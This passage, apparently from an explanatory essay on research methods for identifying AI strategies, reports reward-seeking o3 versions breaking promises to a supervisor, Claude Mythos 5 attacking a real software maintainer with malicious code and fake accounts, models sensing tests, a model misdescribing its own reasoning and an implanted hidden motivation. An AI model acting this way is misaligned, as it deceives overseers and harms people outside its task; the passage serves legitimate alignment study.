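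The ratio of 38 to 1 compares the two rules only with each other, and both may be wrong. With two possible actions, a coin toss would also give each action the cook took a probability of 0.5, so the ratio shows only that the weight rule predicts better than chance. Perhaps the cook really turns the oven off when the fat starts to smoke. If a rule based on smoke gave each action the cook took a probability of 0.8, it would beat the weight rule by (0.8 / 0.6)²⁰, or about 315 to 1.

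The rules also need to beat a baseline that only repeats common actions. Suppose the cook left the oven on 18 times and turned it off twice, and had done so in the same proportions on the earlier evenings. "She usually leaves it on" then gives a probability of 0.9 to leaving it on and 0.1 to turning it off. Its lead over the weight rule is

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.6²⁰ ≈ 41 to 1,

although it says nothing about when she will turn the oven off. The baseline gains all its advantage on the 18 routine occasions. On the other two, the weight rule beats it by 36 to 1. If the weight rule gave 0.95 to the routine actions and still gave 0.6 to the other two, it would beat the baseline by about 95 to 1 overall.

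A researcher who scores only the interesting moments must choose them by the situation, not by what the cook did next. Otherwise, "she always turns it off" could get a perfect score because only the two occasions when she turned it off were counted.

Prediction also can't separate the weight and colour rules if every large chicken browns early and no small one does.

### Changing the task so that the candidates disagree

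Cherep and colleagues describe simulated robots, some of which had learned to walk using their sensors, while others moved their legs in a fixed rhythm that ignored the sensors. On the usual benchmarks, the fixed rhythm was competitive with the learned methods. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned methods got much worse and the rhythm kept working. Changing the colour of the floor would not have distinguished the two, because neither would be expected to respond to it.

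A perturbation can also have side effects. The cook might leave the oven on because the foil disrupted her routine, and the researcher would wrongly credit the colour rule. It helps to test a second change that should make her turn the oven off early if she follows that rule, such as brushing a small chicken with honey so that it browns early.

| Change | Weight rule | Colour rule | Put off her routine |
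|---|---|---|---|
| Large chicken under foil | Off | On | On |
| Small chicken with honey | On | Off | On |

Each explanation now predicts a different pair of results. The researcher should repeat both dinners several times in case of a slip.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

During reinforcement learning, a language model gets its reward from a *grader*, usually an automatic process that scores its work. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make them produce different behaviour.

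The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the model's instructions would be a poor test, because a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The training is like putting a false weight label on the chicken, which changes what the cook believes without changing the chicken. Further training changes the model and not the task, but it works like a perturbation because nobody has to know which internal activity it alters.

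In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, which made the results misleading. The researchers had trained one model, for example, to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents said that EU law preferred a certain style of code, this model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A researcher who saw only the change in style would have thought that the model was following EU law.

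They therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred style X and users preferred style Y. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of runs in which a copy used style X, the measure is

R(grader wants X, users want Y) − R(grader wants Y, users want X).

A positive result means the model follows the grader rather than users, and a negative result means the reverse. A general tendency to use style X raises both terms, so it cancels out. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better.

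Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. For the model trained to please the grader, the difference was 81 percentage points on one set of short tasks when the grader was compared with the user. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about how to interpret a single reading. Comparing versions of the same model is safer, because any bias in the documents should affect all the versions.

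They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law on questions of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training. This counts against the idea that later versions had simply become more obedient to everyone.

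The researchers also tested honesty, this time with the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
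| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. We would expect this if it already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, though the experiment can't confirm that. Anyone who tested the late version only after it learned that the grader rewards honesty would have thought it trustworthy.

These results come from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the shift towards the grader was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed. The method also relies on the documents changing only the beliefs they describe, but Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after the extra training.

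### Replaying a security incident

Sometimes a solver has done something alarming and the researcher wants to know why. If the solver is a language-model agent, the researcher can restart it from a saved point in its run, change the information it has, and let it continue.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*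 (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have made an honest mistake in thinking they were simulated. It may instead have engaged in *motivated reasoning*, adopting this idea because it made the attack acceptable. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the model learns that the maintainer is real. If it made an honest mistake, it should stop, but if its reasoning was motivated, it may well carry on.

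Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this difference. On long tasks, a model's earlier work gets condensed into a summary from which it continues. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then did two things with each version of the summary:

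- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. Another program made up realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
- They asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, the model's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. But even with all 16, the model went on to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

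The model's answers to the questions changed as the researchers added information to the summary, so it could use what was there. The instruction not to attack stopped most of the attacks, so the summary could also affect its actions. Learning that the target was a real, unrelated person did not stop most of them. This is strong evidence that the attacks were not an honest mistake that better information would have corrected.

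It is weaker evidence for motivated reasoning, because the task, unlike a direct question, did not raise the subject of harm, and the model may not have considered it while working. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

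The model's arguments are better evidence of motivated reasoning. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, and if the file is equally likely under both explanations, it favours neither. All the arguments that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should also produce some bad arguments that the maintainer was real, although there was so much good evidence for that conclusion that bad arguments for it were hardly necessary.

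Another replay could help separate inattention from motivated reasoning. The researcher could interrupt the task to ask the model who might be harmed, without forbidding anything, and then let it continue. Inattention would be the better explanation if the attacks stopped, and motivated reasoning would be if the model gave a new reason why the maintainer couldn't be real.

The replays were simulations, so a model that said so was right, and it might behave differently in a real setting. This weakness is hard to remove. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it so often recognised the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. The other six models, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The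 result also depended on the wording of the question, since the mismatch between words and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### Swapping one internal state for another

A replay changes the model's input. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also change the computation between input and answer, but they first have to find where in the model to intervene.

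An *attribution graph* maps which of a model's internal features contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for something, such as a place. The model's own features overlap too much to read, so researchers train a more readable substitute to imitate the model, then trace the path from question to answer through the substitute.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an example from Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". This suggests that the model works in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. However, it might have learned to go straight from Dallas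 to Austin, with the "Texas" feature becoming active but not contributing to the answer. Similarly, an area can light up on a saliency map even if the agent doesn't use it the way a viewer supposes.

The researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have changed its answer.

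Swapping Texas for California combines two changes that are also worth making separately. If removing Texas makes "Austin" less likely, the model was relying on Texas. If adding California produces "Sacramento", the model can use a state to find its capital, but it might normally answer another way.

The same study found that a model did not report the strategy it used to add two numbers. The model estimated the size of the total and, in parallel, found the last digit. For 36 + 59, it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Even a wrong answer might not reveal which method a solver used, because forgetting to carry and estimating ten too low would both give 85.

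Each attribution graph takes so much skilled work that researchers can't draw one for every answer a model gives. The graph also describes the substitute model, which may reach the original model's answers in a different way. The Texas test partly addresses this problem, because "Sacramento" came from the original model. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the features that the researchers changed still came from the substitute.

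### Turning internal activity into text

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that describes internal activity in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one moment, and writes a short description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
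3. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description scores. Training improves both copies together.

If h is the original list, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average of all the lists, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose each list contains one number, which is 2 at one moment and 8 at another. Guessing their average, 5, both times gives squared errors that add up to 18. If the reconstructions are 3 and 7, the squared errors add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 2/18 ≈ 0.89. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

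Some of Anthropic's evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from an auditing game. The researchers gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. None of the auditors had access to the data that implanted the motivation. An auditor who could use the descriptions identified it in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but auditors with other tools did so in under 3%.

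The descriptions can also be wrong. According to one description, the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Anyone can catch this error by reading the text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state, not that it is right about what the state does. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good without the second part, or with a false second part that happened to lead to the same numbers.

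Anthropic's own checks give this objection some support. Removing a true statement about the text from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but false statements were more useful when they were on a related subject. We would expect this if the score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the right numbers, not on whether the description is true. The rate of invented details in the descriptions also stayed about the same as training continued.

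The best reply comes from Anthropic's interventions. In one, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the numbers from both versions, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. The second line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. In another, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed too.

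These experiments tested what the states do, which the reconstruction score can't measure. If the description of the rabbit plan is true, changing the plan should change the ending, and it often did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the states affect the model's choices, but they argue that the edit may work like a new instruction. In their view, we still don't know whether the second state is a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to choose odd numbers.

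At least two of these readings predict different behaviour, which is what matters for studying strategies. After making the edit, a researcher could ask the model to get the lowest score it can. A model that uses the information that even numbers are penalised should now choose even numbers, while one that merely tends towards odd numbers should keep choosing them. This test might not be able to distinguish a stored instruction from a belief, but then the difference wouldn't affect the prediction.

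The reply covers only the statements that someone has tested in this way. Anthropic also reports that, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions contained signs that the model knew it was being tested, though the model hardly ever said so. The figure was under 1% in real conversations. The researchers checked this by making the tests more realistic and by strengthening or weakening the corresponding internal state, and the measure moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that registered only artificial wording would have produced the same results. A better test would use real requests that sound artificial, such as a teacher's made-up exercise, together with test questions taken from real conversations, because the two explanations predict opposite results for these.

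Such tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. It also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A researcher can reasonably treat a text description of a model's internal activity much like a verbal report.

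### Choosing a test

Stronger tests usually take more work and cover fewer cases. The Texas swap shows how one model answered one question, while prediction can cover every recorded run. It therefore makes sense to discard most candidate strategies using prediction, then test the few that remain with perturbations and interventions.

| Test | What it can rule out | Can it be used on people? |
|---|---|---|
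| Predicting new runs | Strategies that fit only the runs they came from | Yes |
| Comparison with common actions | Strategies that score well only because the solver nearly always does the same thing | Yes |
| Perturbing the task | Strategies that predict a different response to the change | Yes, but people may guess the purpose or remember the last attempt |
| Giving two copies opposite beliefs | Indifference to a party's wishes, or loyalty to its opponent | Partly. Researchers can tell two groups opposite things, but can't copy a person |
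| Replaying a run with new information | A mistake that the information would have corrected | No. A similar task is the nearest substitute |
| Swapping an internal state | Explanations in which that state plays no part | Only crudely, by stimulating an area of the brain |
| Reconstructing activity from text | Descriptions that fail to identify the state, but not false accounts of what it does | No |
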